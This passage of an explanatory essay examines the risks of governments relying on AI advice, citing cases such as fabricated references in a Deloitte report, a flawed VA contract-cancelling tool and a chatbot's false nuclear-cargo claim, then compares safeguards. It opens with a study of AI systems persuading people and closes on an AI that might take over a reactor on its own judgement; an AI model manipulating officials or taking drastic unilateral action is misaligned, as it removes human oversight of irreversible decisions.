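The experiment may exaggerate the danger in government. The AI systems were instructed to persuade, which an adviser might not be, and the participants were paid volunteers who bore no responsibility for the policies. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A minister might also become less convinced after a few months, but any order she had already signed would still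 be in force. The same persuasive skill could also help an AI system correct a leader's mistake, provided the leader kept listening.

### Three cases from government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a $290,000 report by the consulting firm Deloitte. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted journalists to the errors. In an email to Deloitte, a deputy secretary at the department demanded a full check of the references and the firm's "personal assurance" that it would verify the corrected report. TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* reports that the firm admitted using AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its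 fee.

This was an embarrassment rather than a disaster, and the error was easy to catch because anyone who looks for an invented paper will find that it doesn't exist. Checking that the papers exist won't reveal when an adviser has drawn a wrong conclusion from real ones.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used an AI tool to help choose which contracts to cancel. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. He wrote the first version of the tool on his second day. ProPublica found that the tool assessed each contract using only about its first 2,500 words. It listed more than 1,000 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

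The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation. ProPublica found that the VA cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Officials might have cancelled these contracts without the tool. The VA said its experts and senior staff reviewed every decision, and Lavingia said VA staff corrected the tool's errors. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

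Outsiders can't tell how well that review worked. Many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions, and two senators complained that the VA had never given them a complete and accurate list of cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica. Lavingia lost his job after he spoke to a magazine about his work, and the VA would not say whether it would keep using the tool.

A case from 2026 came much closer to severe harm. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. According to CNN's account, as relayed in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and details of the ship's cargo list, and the chatbot wrongly identified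 the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report.

Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, caught the mistake and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". The account depends on unnamed sources, and boarding a ship would not necessarily have led to war. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* also points out that it is unclear which checks the report had gone through earlier. The mistake had reached officials in the usual format of an intelligence report, where it no longer looked like a chatbot's guess.

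### Safeguards and how they fail

Some safeguards work only if someone suspects the advice is wrong. Others can limit the damage even when everyone believes it, and these matter more for sincere errors.

| Safeguard | How it limits a mistake | Main cost | Does it work if nobody suspects a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named human responsibility | Gives one person a strong reason to check | Officials may reject good advice to protect themselves | Only if that person checks anyway |
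| Independent second opinion | Has someone else work from the same evidence | Duplicated work and delay | Sometimes |
| Protected dissent | Lets doubters speak without risking their jobs | Time spent on objections that turn out to be wrong | No |
| Trial before national adoption | Reveals harm while few people are exposed | Most people wait longer for a good policy | Yes, if the harm appears in time |
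| Limits on irreversible steps | Leaves a way to go back | Slower action, and reserves that may never be needed | Yes |

Making a named person responsible for a document does little if that person signs it without reading it. Solly Malatsi, a South African minister, had to withdraw a draft national AI policy in 2026 because it contained invented references. He explained in iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that his office had examined the substance closely but taken the references on trust. People may also take responsibility only after a mistake has affected a decision. West Midlands Police in England used a false claim from Microsoft's Copilot to help justify banning an Israeli football club's fans from a match. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable admitted this only after repeatedly telling Parliament that the force had not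 used AI. He has since left the post, and the police watchdog is investigating him and four others (IOPC, 2026).

Threatening to punish people for mistakes may make the mistakes harder to find. After Chernobyl, the plant's deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, went to prison, while the Kurchatov Institute's director played down the fault in the control rods. Anyone held responsible for using an AI's advice needs enough time and information to check it, and the power to refuse it.

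A second opinion is of little use if the reviewer starts from the first adviser's conclusion. Another AI model may also share the first one's errors, but 36 per cent of British business leaders in a commercial survey said they checked AI output with a different AI tool, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. It would be better to give the evidence, without the recommendation, to a person or team with different training and ask what they would do. This could take weeks for a large plan, so few offices would do it for routine decisions.

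Dissent can be formally allowed and still be useless. Before Lavingia arrived, VA staff who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in at most 255 characters, and some had only a few hours to do so. That is enough space to object but not to explain a complicated risk. Employees also feared losing their jobs if they spoke to reporters. Dissent is most needed when a false claim fits what an organisation already believes. In the West Midlands case, the police inspectorate blamed "confirmation bias" as well as AI (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*).

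A trial is not a safeguard if officials go ahead whatever the result. Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested an AI tool that summarises interviews with applicants. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, 9 per cent of the summaries in the pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office still gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026, and its experts checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced from April to July. At those rates, 10,000 summaries would include 900 faulty ones, and the experts would check about three of them. Open Rights Group campaigns against using AI in immigration decisions, but it took its figures from ministers' answers and official documents. Caseworkers may catch some errors by reading the full interview, though that would take much of the time the tool is meant to save.

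A trial is more likely to affect the decision if officials agree on and publish beforehand what result would stop the plan. If they don't publish that criterion, they could quietly change it once the results come in.

Limits on irreversible steps are the most useful safeguard when the other four have missed the mistake. A government can keep a grain reserve, leave some districts on the old method, or set a date when a law will lapse unless somebody renews it. None of these measures requires anyone to know what will go wrong. Such limits become a formality when officials treat a step as reversible just because they could cancel the order. The VA could replace a canceled contract with a new one, but that would not necessarily undo the effects of the gap between them. As Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight told ProPublica, "There's a lot of dominoes that go with canceling just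 one contract."

AI developers have set similar limits for their own models. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude tells the model to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own, because Claude may lack context, be unable to verify what it has been told, or reason its way to a harmful conclusion through steps that each seem plausible. These reasons would apply to many human planners too. Claude's errors can also repeat across many conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, likewise asks them to avoid unintended side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse.

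A model that follows these rules will sometimes hold back when it is right. An AI system at Chernobyl that understood the control rods could have warned the operators, but it should not have taken over the reactor. The rules can also become a formality if an AI agent asks for permission so often that people approve its requests without reading them. And they mainly restrict what a model does itself, so a model could follow every rule about acting on its own judgement and still sincerely recommend a disastrous farm policy that a ministry then adopts.
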